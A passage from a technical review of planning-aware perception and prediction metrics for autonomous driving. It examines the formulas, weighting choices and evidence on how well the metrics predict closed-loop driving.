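Ivanovic and Pavone use the weight $f = 1 + \max(0,\ g - g_{\text{true}})$ here, which gives 1.33 for the first prediction and 1.00 for the second. They report that the first scores 25% higher, but by their formula it scores 33% higher. The 25% is the difference as a share of the larger score.

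The formula gives extra weight only to the prediction that would make the car swerve or brake unnecessarily. The other prediction is arguably the more dangerous mistake, because it understates the threat from the oncoming vehicle.

Using a gradient also has the odd effect that a collision feature would give no extra weight to an object reported exactly where the car will be. The collision features are Gaussian bumps, which are flat at the top. If $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles in units of the bump's width, the slope is $d\,e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 0.03 at $d = 3$, 0.61 at $d = 1$, and 0 at $d = 0$.

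### The demonstrator's priorities

For the simulation, Ivanovic and Pavone learned the weights from 64 runs of GA3C-CADRL, an existing collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Feature | Learned weight |
| --- | --- |
| Squared distance to the goal | 1.21 |
| Control effort | 4.19 |
| Closeness to the other vehicle now | 0.37 |
| Predicted closeness one step ahead | 0.35 |

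The developers of that policy set its reward for reaching the goal at four times its penalty for a collision. Ivanovic and Pavone say their method recovers this ratio almost exactly, though the learned weights give ratios of 3.3 and 3.5. The comparison is also rough, because the goal weight multiplies a squared distance and the collision weights multiply a bump of fixed height, so the ratio depends on the units of distance.

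Even so, the learned cost seems to reflect how the demonstrator balanced reaching the goal against avoiding collisions. A metric built on that cost would weight perception errors by the same trade-off, whether or not that trade-off is suitable for a car on a public road.

For real traffic, Ivanovic and Pavone learned six weights from 128 nuScenes scenes with human drivers. The largest, 11.9, was for closeness to the nearest road user, and the smallest, 0.000003, was for distance to the goal. That weight has to be tiny because the squared distance to the goal can be very large, so it doesn't mean the drivers hardly cared about arriving. When Ivanovic and Pavone minimized the learned cost on new scenes, the largest error in each path averaged about 0.6 metres in one direction and 0.7 in the other, so the learned cost reproduces these drivers' paths fairly well.

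They then used the gradients to evaluate the Megvii detector. They divided each object's nuScenes matching distance by $1 + g_a$, so a 2-metre limit becomes 1 metre for an object with a gradient of 1. The detector's average precision on cars fell. It could not have risen, because the change can only tighten the limits, so the fall shows only that some errors affected objects that matter to the plan. The errors with the highest gradients were phantom objects right next to the car, much like the one Philion and colleagues found with PKL.

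They also tested Trajectron++, a model that predicts where road users will go. Its most likely predictions for vehicles were most accurate for those that most influenced the car's plan. Its predictions for pedestrians were worst for those with moderate influence.

### How hard the car would have to brake

Kaul and colleagues don't need a cost function. They calculate the braking or steering that an error would require and report it in physical units. For a phantom, the required braking is the constant deceleration that brings the car down to the phantom's speed just before reaching it:

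$$a = \frac{(v - u)^2}{2\,[R - (v - u)\,t]}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $u$ the phantom's speed, $R$ the distance between them, and $t$ the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. For a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a stationary phantom 40 metres ahead,

$$a = \frac{15^2}{2\,(40 - 4.5)} \approx 3.2\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average of this deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. Suppose the phantom appears in three nuScenes frames, half a second apart, while the recorded car keeps driving at 15 m/s. The required braking rises from 3.2 to 4.0 and then 5.5 m/s². The average of 4.2 m/s² over 1.5 seconds gives an FSR of 6.3 m/s. Kaul and colleagues rate an FSR above 2.5 m/s as critical and one above 5 m/s as imminent.

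FSR has the units of speed, but it can be larger than any speed a car could lose. The worst value on nuScenes is 200 m/s (720 km/h), which equals the cap on braking (10 m/s²) multiplied by the length of a scene (20 seconds). The recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding braking that a real car would already have done.

The averaging can inflate the score further, because the average covers only the frames that require braking, while the duration covers every frame of the phantom. A phantom that lasts ten frames (5 s) and requires braking at 4 m/s² in only one of them gets an FSR of 5 × 4 = 20 m/s. Braking at that rate for one frame (0.5 s) would reduce the speed by only 2 m/s.

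### Missed objects

For a missed object, the calculation also includes the object's acceleration $a_o$, which is negative if it is braking. Solving the equations of Kaul and colleagues for the car's deceleration gives

$$a = \frac{(v - u - a_o t)^2}{2\left[R - (v-u)\,t + \tfrac12 a_o t^2\right]} - a_o.$$

The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest required deceleration reached while the detector misses the object. If the car is following another at the same speed, 20 metres behind, and the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the required deceleration is about 3.0 m/s². Time to collision, a common measure of danger that divides distance by closing speed, is infinite at that moment because the gap is not yet shrinking. In the nuScenes results, 32% of the missed objects with an MDR above 3 m/s² had a time to collision of more than 4 seconds.

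A car can also steer around an obstacle. Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the smallest sideways acceleration that avoids the collision:

$$\text{LEA} = \frac{2\,\Delta y}{(t_{\text{coll}} - t)^2},$$

where $\Delta y$ is the sideways distance the car still has to gain and $t_{\text{coll}}$ is the time until the predicted collision. Two vehicles 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with a half-metre margin. If the obstacle is directly ahead and the collision is 2.3 seconds away, the LEA is 2 × 2.3 / 2² = 1.15 m/s².

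In one nuScenes scene, the BEVFusion detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. The MDR reached the cap of 10 m/s², but the LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough. The calculation does not check whether the next lane was free.

### Why most of the critical misses were off the road ahead

Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds, including an MDR threshold of 4 m/s² for misses. These figures depend on which objects the method includes as collision risks. It includes any object that could meet the car within five seconds if both accelerated moderately, ignoring lanes and road boundaries. The assumed sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² can move a vehicle 25 metres in that time, so the method includes oncoming traffic and even objects beyond the edge of the road.

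As a result, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the car's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, which projects each vehicle along a single path, kept only 2% of the misses and 1% of the phantoms, but it could overlook a collision caused by a sudden manoeuvre.

The scores also depend on the matching rule. If a detector places a car 2.1 metres from its true position, just beyond the 2-metre limit, the car counts as missed and may get a high MDR, even though a planner could probably cope with the error. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find scenes worth examining and warn against using them for safety certification or in place of closed-loop validation.

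### Too near or too far

Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, keep average precision but change what counts as a correct detection. Their planning-aware average precision leaves out hidden objects because, they argue, these often have little effect on the plan. That would exclude a pedestrian behind a van, although a careful driver might slow down for her.

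For the remaining objects, the score compares the reported and true distances to the object's surface nearest the car. If the reported surface is more than 0.5 metres too far away, the detection doesn't count as a match. The 0.5 metres represents the safety margin a planner keeps around obstacles. Otherwise, the score matches boxes by the average displacement of their four corners, with limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. A car reported 0.75 metres too far away scores 0, while one reported 0.75 metres too near scores 0.75.

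This nearly reverses the weighting in the head-on example, which put the extra penalty on the error that exaggerated the threat. Tanaka and colleagues checked their choice in closed-loop simulation with the nuPlan benchmark. They gave a planner the true objects, with some moved 0.6 metres nearer or farther.

| Objects moved | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
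| Within 20 m, moved nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m, moved farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, the direction of the error affected the driving score, but mAP did not reflect it. Moving the objects nearer slightly raised the driving score because the car kept a larger distance. The planning-aware score reflects the direction of the error but not the effect of range. Moving distant objects farther away lowered the planning-aware score to 25.0, about the same as for nearby objects, although the loss in driving score was 24 times smaller. Tanaka and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their claim that the score represents the difference between nearby and distant objects well.

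The size of the shift also helped the metric, because 0.6 metres was just over the 0.5-metre margin and so every object moved farther away failed to match. A shift of 0.4 metres would not have triggered the rule.

When Tanaka and colleagues applied the planning-aware score to real detectors, the ranking differed from the mAP ranking. BEVFusion had the highest mAP, at 68.4 compared with 56.3 for CenterPoint, but CenterPoint had the higher planning-aware score, at 36.9 compared with 26.0. They did not run these detectors in closed loop, so the results don't show whether a car would drive better with CenterPoint.

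### Weighting by distance

A simpler approach gives nearby objects more weight, as SDE-APD does in the tests of TIP. Kaul and colleagues describe several variants, including one that weights missed pedestrians by their position and estimated time to collision, and another that gives more weight to the near side of each box. In PKL, by Philion and colleagues, a learned planner determines how distance affects the weighting, whereas in a distance-weighted score an engineer chooses the weights and other people can read them.

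Ivanovic and Pavone consider distance a poor guide to importance, because the road users nearest to the car are often pedestrians on the pavement who have no effect on its plan. The distance that matters also depends on speed and on the road surface. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, take both into account with a stopping-distance rule. A camera system has to recognise a stop sign with enough confidence before the car is closer than

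$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}\ \text{metres},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 48 km/h (30 mph) and with a reaction time of one second, the limit is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Under this rule, a detector that first recognises the sign at 35 metres passes in dry weather and fails in the rain.

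The rule also depends on a judgment about how hard the car should brake. Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a comfortable stop, but stopping within the dry limit takes a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s². Kaul and colleagues class anything above 6 m/s² as emergency braking and 2 m/s² or less as comfortable. At 2 m/s², the car would have to recognise the sign from 58 metres away, more than twice the stated limit.

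### Weighting by injury

None of these scores accounts for what happens to the person the car hits. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2020) includes this directly. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and starts with ordinary measures of how many objects the system finds and how well the boxes overlap. It requires a closer fit for nearby objects. For a box with a fit of 0.5, it halves the overlap score right next to the car but reduces it by only a quarter at the edge of the evaluated range.

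The score then identifies missed objects that could lead to a collision. It predicts the movement of each object for slightly longer than the car would need to stop. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules. Volk and colleagues estimate the impact speed and assign each critical miss a factor:

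| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probable death | 0 |

The lowest factor in each frame multiplies the score, and a separate factor lowers the score for late detection. The four injury levels follow German accident categories, but the factors mostly divide the scale evenly, and no injury data support halving the score for a serious injury.

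In one example from the KITTI driving dataset, a system correctly detected five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist in a critical position. It would also have scored 0 if it had missed every object, so once one error is likely to be fatal, the score doesn't reflect how many others there are.

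The weighting can change which detector scores higher. Across the KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the four levels with statistical injury models. The same University of Tübingen group developed the earlier score, but now argues that the score's factors for late detection and collisions largely measure the same thing, and that its safe-distance rule does not select relevant objects well enough in dangerous situations.

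In the new score, the weight of a missed object is its criticality multiplied by the severity of the likely collision. Criticality depends partly on the time to collision $T$ in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(T - 2.5)}}.$$

Criticality is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. It also covers near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres gets a criticality of 1, because pedestrians can change direction abruptly. The worst error in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst 4 times as much.

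For pedestrians, severity depends on the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. The underlying model gives the probability of death at speed $V$ and age $A$ as

$$P = \frac{e^{x}}{1 + e^{x}}, \qquad x = -8.0941 + 0.0012\,V^2 + 0.0525\,A.$$

A collision at 50 km/h has a 3% chance of killing a 30-year-old and a 29% chance of killing an 80-year-old. The severity weights are much closer, at 0.60 and 0.74, because the score uses the probability of death only when it is at least 50%. Below that, it uses the probability of death or serious injury.

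The formula therefore counts missing the older pedestrian as about 23% worse. An older person is more likely to die from the same impact, but that alone doesn't settle whether a perception score should count the two misses differently. Anyone using the formula also has to supply or assume an age for every pedestrian in the test data.

### Comparing the assumptions about severity

| Score | What makes an error more serious | Treatment of phantoms | Does it matter who is hit? |
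| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning-informed error | Greater effect on a cost learned from drivers | Weighted by the same cost | No |
| FSR, MDR and LEA | More braking or steering | Braking multiplied by duration | No |
| Planning-aware average precision | Object reported over 0.5 m too far away | Ordinary false positive | No |
| Safety score of 2020 | Worse expected injury | Ordinary false positive | Yes, by type of road user |
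| EPSM | Higher criticality and likelihood of injury | Severity defined only for misses | Yes, including a pedestrian's age |

The scores that account for injury provide little information about phantoms. In the 2020 score, a phantom directly ahead counts the same as one behind the car. FSR and MDR cover both kinds of error, but they give the same result for a parked car as for a person standing in the same place.

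Kaul and colleagues also report FSR and MDR separately, without weighting needless braking against missed objects. On nuScenes cars, BEVFusion caused far less needless braking than the tracker AB3DMOT, with a total FSR of 4,723 m/s against 60,242 m/s. But it left more danger undetected, with a total MDR of 9,766 m/s² against 7,550 m/s². A developer choosing between them has to decide how much needless braking is acceptable to avoid a miss.

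## Whether the metrics predict how a car drives

A developer who picks the detector with the best score on recorded data expects the car to drive better with it. Schreier and colleagues tested this by having a simulated car drive in CARLA using each of 16 detectors. Ordinary accuracy scores predicted driving performance better than the planner-centric scores they tried, although they did not try PKL or TIP.

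### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier and colleagues trained eight LiDAR detector designs and kept two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. They ran each version in the pipeline from the first section, always with the same tracker, controller and PlanT planner. With each version, the simulated car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic across six towns.

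Schreier and colleagues compared several offline metrics with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with infraction penalties, and with the number of collisions the car was involved in. For average precision, a detected box had to overlap the true box by 70% to count as correct, and for NDS the two centres had to be within 1 metre of each other. The planner-centric metric, path difference, was the distance between the waypoints PlanT produced from the true objects and those it produced from the tracked detections.

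The table gives the correlations across the 16 detectors, without their signs. A value of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

| Offline metric | Driving score | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Path difference, all waypoints | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Path difference, last waypoint only | 0.703 | 0.653 |

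NDS correlates better with the driving score than average precision does, partly because it matches detections by distance instead of overlap. Without its error terms, NDS differed from average precision only in the matching rule, and its correlation was still 0.82. Giving heading errors more weight lowered the correlation, although PKL is especially sensitive to them. PlanT may depend less on heading than PKL's planner does.

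All five metrics correlate fairly well with driving performance, so a developer can use any of them to discard poor detectors before running a three-day simulation. The ranking of the metrics is much less certain. If the 16 detectors were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation with the driving score would be 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.47 to 0.92 for the path difference. The uncertainty is larger than this because the detectors form eight pairs, and the two detectors in each pair share a design. However, comparing the metrics directly on the same detectors could distinguish them more clearly than these intervals suggest, and the gap between the metrics is wider for collisions than for the driving score.

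Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline metrics on logs from each detector's own drives. If a detector's mistakes led the car into awkward positions, those positions were in its test data. A benchmark such as nuScenes contains only scenes that a human driver reached, so the correlations there could well be lower.

### Path differences are not PKL or TIP

The path difference came from the same planner that drove the car, an advantage that PKL usually lacks. It still predicted collisions less well than average precision did.

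One possible reason is that the average path difference adds up harmless jitter. If a detector loses the car ahead for one second in a ten-minute drive, and the planned path is off by 5 metres during that second, the average rises by less than 1 centimetre. A constant wobble of 10 centimetres in the planned path raises it by 10 centimetres, even if the wobble never causes a problem. Average precision ignores small shifts in the detected boxes as long as they still match the labelled ones.

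The result doesn't show whether PKL or TIP would do better, because PlanT returns a single path, without the probabilities that PKL needs or the utilities that TIP needs. Like PKL, the path difference ignores how much harm a change of path does, a weakness that TIP is meant to avoid. Schreier and colleagues therefore warn only against using planner-centric metrics on their own, and they note that another planner might use different cues.

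### Why distance weighting helped with collisions only

Schreier and colleagues also weighted each object by the inverse of its distance, so that an object 5 metres away counts ten times as much as one 50 metres away. This raised average precision's correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955, the highest value they mention. But its correlation with the driving score fell, and the same happened when they weighted NDS by distance.

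They expected the gain for collisions, since many crashes probably happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the car. They attribute the loss to distance weighting favouring detectors that make the car drive defensively and complete less of its route. For example, a car that completes 60% of a route without a collision gets a driving score of 60. A car that completes the whole route but hits a vehicle gets the same score, because the penalty factor for that collision is 0.60. A metric that separates these two cars perfectly by collisions would wrongly predict a difference in driving score.

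The collision count is also a total for the whole test, not a rate per kilometre. A car that gets stuck early has fewer chances to hit anything, so some of the 0.955 may come from cars that drove less.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split between safety and progress when they compared eight driving systems. The part of NAVSIM's score that measures progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop driving score, while the part that measures collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. The correlation for collision avoidance is hard to interpret because the systems' scores varied so little, from 97.8 to 99.5. Still, SafeDrive, the system with the best collision avoidance, came third on NAVSIM's overall score and only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the protocol behind these scores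 reports slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

### The same detectors with two planners

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of planner matters. It fed the output of three camera detectors, each as released and after adaptation to a new car's cameras, to two planners. The other road users followed their recorded paths. The table shows the share of 16-second driving events that each planner completed successfully.

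| Detector | Vehicle mAP | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| StreamPETR, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Autoware's detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Sparse4D, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |

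Across the six detectors, mAP has a correlation of 0.95 with the success of PDM-Closed and 0.80 with that of Diffusion Planner. But the released StreamPETR detects almost nothing on the new car, and without it the correlations drop to 0.81 and 0.09.

Five detectors are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop shows how much a single very poor detector can raise the correlation. Weaker detectors may also have raised the correlation that Schreier and colleagues found, though by less, since half of their detectors were trained for only half as long. Developers usually choose between good detectors, and the correlation is likely to be weaker among those.

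Diffusion Planner also did better with four of the six detectors than with the true objects. If a planner drives no better with perfect information, its success rate is a poor test of any perception metric.

### Driving systems without a separate detector

Most research on how offline results relate to closed-loop results concerns end-to-end systems, where the offline metric compares the system's action with a human or expert driver's. In an early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA and compared each network's steering error with how often it reached its destination. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, typically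 because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Changing the test data improved the correlation more than changing the metric did. Counting only steering errors above a threshold raised the correlation to about 0.65. Adding images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77, even with plain squared error. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, which an expert's drive rarely includes. This supports the suspicion that Schreier and colleagues got higher correlations by using the detectors' own logs than they would have with a fixed dataset.

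Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found even weaker correlations. They tested 82 end-to-end systems on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. Two of the threshold metrics from 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The 2018 study used simpler routes and let the networks control only the steering, which may explain why these metrics correlated better with driving there.

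Their remedy gives more weight to errors in situations where the system is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input, each time with a different random set of its units switched off, and measure the variance $u_i$ of the predicted actions. The uncertainty-weighted error is then

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i, \hat a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the expert's action, $\hat a_i$ the system's action, and $L_t$ an ordinary error measure such as the absolute or squared error. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly uncertainty counts, and the $\beta_t$ are tuned weights. With $\gamma = 1$, an error where the variance is 0.04 counts four times as much as an equal error where it is 0.01.

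This metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier metric's. When Aich and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks, the correlation rose to 0.80. In tests on small remote-controlled vehicles, the metric did best in short indoor runs with traffic lights and moving toys, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better on a longer outdoor route.

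The 0.69 may be somewhat too high. Many of the 82 systems were copies of one network with 10% to 30% of its units switched off during driving. Switching off more units probably makes a network both less consistent and worse at driving, which would favour a metric based on inconsistency. Relying on inconsistency is also a safety problem, because a system that overlooks a pedestrian every time has low variance, so the metric gives that error little weight.

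Zhu and colleagues studied a mechanism that makes offline scores misleading. When they trained a planner further on an open-loop driving score, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but the planner's closed-loop success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. The planner tended to begin each plan about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. Such errors barely affect the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 when they made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster. But the car made a new plan every 0.53 seconds and drove only the first part of each, so it repeated the error every time.

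They also tested a compromise that keeps the recorded images but updates the car's speed and position according to its own plans. In two comparisons between planners, the more successful planner scored better on this test in 73% and 69% of the events where the outcomes differed, compared with only 43% and 49% on the ordinary open-loop test. Nobody seems to have tried this on detectors, where it would show whether small, repeated errors in distance or speed add up.

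### The missing tests of PKL and TIP

No published study appears to test whether PKL or TIP predicts closed-loop driving. Work that relies on PKL to judge planning, such as *Object criticality for safer navigation*, therefore makes an assumption that still needs testing.

The criticality scores have much the same limitation. Kaul and colleagues point out that a car in closed-loop driving can compensate for an error by replanning, which their open-loop scores can't reflect. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM, their injury-based score, on simulated accidents with artificial sensor errors. Their test shows how the score responds to dangerous misses, but not whether a car using a detector with a better score would have fewer accidents.

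The closest test is of another safety-oriented score. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four scores matched the collision rate in a closed-loop simulation.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC precision | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

USC stands for "uncompromising spatial constraints". It multiplies the share of the object that the reported box covers, as seen from the car, by a factor that drops below 1 if the box is farther away than the object. If the near side of a truck is 10 metres away and the detector places it at 11 metres with 90% coverage, the score is about 0.9 × 10/11 = 0.82. A box at 9 metres that covers the truck completely gets 1. NDS-USC is the average of NDS and the mean USC precision. It predicts collisions better than either part alone, so the two parts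 probably respond to different errors.

This is encouraging for safety-weighted scores, but the group that ran the test also developed the metric, and collisions were the only outcome it measured. In an earlier paper, *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Liao, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could satisfy the safety requirement by placing every object just in front of the car, so that the car never moves. NDS-USC limits this problem by including NDS. The distance-weighting result is still a reason to measure progress as well as collisions before relying on NDS-USC.

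### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would compare detectors that have the same NDS but different PKL or TIP scores. Researchers could create them by adding errors to the true objects. One detector could report phantom objects ahead of the car and another the same number behind it, with both adjusted to have equal NDS. If PKL measures something useful that NDS misses, the car should drive worse with the first. Tanaka and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment by moving objects 0.6 metres nearer or farther.

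The next step would be to repeat the comparison with real detectors, since artificial errors may lack the patterns that cause trouble on the road. If the true correlations were those that Schreier and colleagues found for NDS and the path difference, and were treated as independent, an 80% chance of detecting the gap between them would require about 70 detectors for collisions and 370 for the driving score. Testing every metric on the same detectors would reduce these numbers. At three days per detector on one graphics card, 70 detectors would take 210 days for each planner, or about a month on eight cards.

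The offline scores should come from one fixed set of recordings, separate from the drives. The experiment needs several planners, so that researchers can compute PKL with one and drive the car with another. Each planner should first drive with the true objects, so that researchers can exclude any planner that perfect perception does not help. Other traffic must react to the car, so that the results include how needless stops affect the vehicles behind it.

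*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) isolates the effect of perception on braking. A route follower that ignores other road users steers and sets the target speed, while a separate controller brakes based on the perception model's output. The simulation covers 155 routes with three random seeds each and records missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. Counting these separately would avoid the problem with the driving score, where a collision and an unfinished route can cancel out. According to the paper, the setup measures braking behaviour, not driving safety as a whole.

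If PKL or TIP predicted how well a car drives only when the car uses the same planner as the metric, a company could still use the score to develop its own car, but it would make a poor public benchmark. If neither metric predicted driving performance better than NDS even then, the extra effort of running a planner would be hard to justify.

A company with a test fleet could check the result on real roads by counting human interventions instead of collisions. At QCraft's rate of one intervention per 111 miles, each detector would need about 11,000 miles to accumulate 100 interventions, a little over a week of the company's test driving. With that many interventions, the rates for two detectors would have to differ by roughly 30% or more to be distinguishable from chance.

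## Training driving perception and prediction for the planner

A developer can also use the planner during training. The mildest methods keep an ordinary accuracy loss but weight some road users more heavily than others. The most far-reaching methods train perception and planning as a single network, and some of these networks don't output a description of the scene.

### Weighting road users by their effect on control

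*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, by McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, changes how the prediction module learns to forecast the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. Normally, training makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. Let $x$ be the past movements of everyone in the scene, $y_n$ the path that road user $n$ then took, and $q_\theta(y_n \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that path. Ordinary training maximises the sum of $\log q_\theta(y_n \mid x)$ over all road users, so a pedestrian behind the car counts as much as one ahead. McAllister and colleagues add a weight for each road user:

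$$\max_\theta \sum_n w_n \log q_\theta(y_n \mid x).$$

One of their two ways to set the weight is counterfactual. It measures how much the car's control would have changed if a single road user had behaved differently:

1. Run the controller $\pi$ on everyone's recorded paths to get the control $u = \pi(y)$.
2. Replace the path of road user $n$ with one sampled from the prediction model, leave all the others as recorded, and run the controller again to get $\hat u_n^k$.
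3. Repeat this for $K$ samples and keep the largest change, $w_n = \max_k \lVert u - \hat u_n^k \rVert_1$.

The controller only has to run forwards, so it can contain rules with no useful gradient and needs no surrogate loss.

Suppose a recording shows the car driving at a steady speed, with an acceleration of 0. One pedestrian is at the kerb ahead and another is on the pavement behind, and both stay on the pavement. The model samples three paths for the pedestrian ahead. Two stay on the pavement, but the third crosses the road and makes the controller brake at 3 m/s², so the weight for this pedestrian is 3. No sampled path of the pedestrian behind changes the control, so the weight for that pedestrian is 0. The table compares two predictors by the log-probability they give to each recorded path.

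| | Pedestrian ahead | Pedestrian behind | Ordinary sum | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor A | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Predictor B | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Predictor A scores better on the ordinary measure, but B scores better on the weighted one because it is more accurate about the pedestrian who affects the car.

Like PKL, the weight measures how much the car's response changes, not how much harm follows. Missing a real crossing by the pedestrian ahead would give a weight of 3, the same as predicting a false one. Replacing one road user at a time can also make weights too low. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car brakes for either one even when the other stays on the pavement, so both can get a weight near 0.

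The other method takes its weights from attention, a standard neural network component that controls how much each input contributes to an output. The network predicts the car's own path together with everyone else's. To predict the car's path, it compares a list of numbers $Q$ computed from the car with lists $K$ computed from each road user and from the car itself:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

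$d_k$ is the length of the lists, and the softmax turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. The network does this several times in parallel, and the average share of road user $n$ becomes the weight $w_n$. If the pedestrian ahead has a weight of 0.35 and the one behind 0.05, an error about the first counts seven times as much. The method learns from recorded drives without running the controller. It gives each road user a single weight, so it can't distinguish which of that road user's possible paths would matter.

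### Results in CARLA

McAllister and colleagues tested the methods on a 200-metre street in CARLA, where pedestrians walk along the pavements and sometimes cross. A fixed controller sets the speed and stops the car short of the nearest predicted collision. The first five rows of the table use the same prediction network, and the last two use the attention network.

| Training loss | Collisions in 100 drives | Mean speed (m/s) | Path error (m) | Control error |
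| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 11 | 9.97 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Counterfactual weight, largest change | 1 | 9.46 | 2.14 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual weight, average change | 7 | 8.86 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Weight from the controller's gradient | 4 | 9.53 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| Control error only | 14 | 10.45 | 3.48 | 0.63 |
| Attention network, unweighted | 11 | 13.79 | 2.61 | 0.63 |
| Attention network, weighted | 9 | 14.36 | 2.58 | 0.64 |

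The counterfactual weight reduced collisions from 11 to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. That reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. A predictor that sampled from the simulator's true distribution led to 2 collisions, so there was little left to gain with this controller. Weighting by the controller's gradient, a close relative of Ivanovic and Pavone's method, led to 4 collisions, but 100 drives are too few to distinguish 4 from 1. The difference between 11 and 9 collisions for the attention network is also well within chance.

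The network in the fifth row, which learned only from the difference in control, had the most collisions. Its control error was also higher than with likelihood training, even though it was trained to reduce that error. This is probably because the loss ignores every path error that leaves the control unchanged, and so discards most of the information in the recordings. Reweighting keeps the likelihood loss, so each weighted path still provides a full training signal.

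The counterfactual weights do, however, change what the predicted probabilities mean. When a pedestrian stays on the pavement, the weight is positive only if at least one of the ten sampled paths crosses. When a pedestrian crosses, the weight is almost always positive, because some sampled path will stay on the pavement. Rare crossings therefore get more weight than their share of the data. Suppose a certain kind of pedestrian crosses in 1% of cases, and the change in control is equally large in both directions. Training then settles at a predicted crossing probability $q$ for which

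$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{1-q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}},$$

which gives $q \approx 0.034$, more than three times the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, the prediction is about 13%.

This cautious error may account for some of the improvement. McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians cross more often in the test than in the training data, so a predictor that overestimated crossings had an advantage. The slightly lower speed would also fit this explanation. McAllister and colleagues tested only one kind of street and one controller, and they say that a clear choice of method would require tests in more settings.

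Engineers can still read the predicted paths, compare them with recordings and connect them to a different controller. But the weights suit the controller used in training. If pedestrians behind the car always have a weight of 0, training never corrects the predictions for them, and those predictions could be poor when a new controller needs them for reversing.

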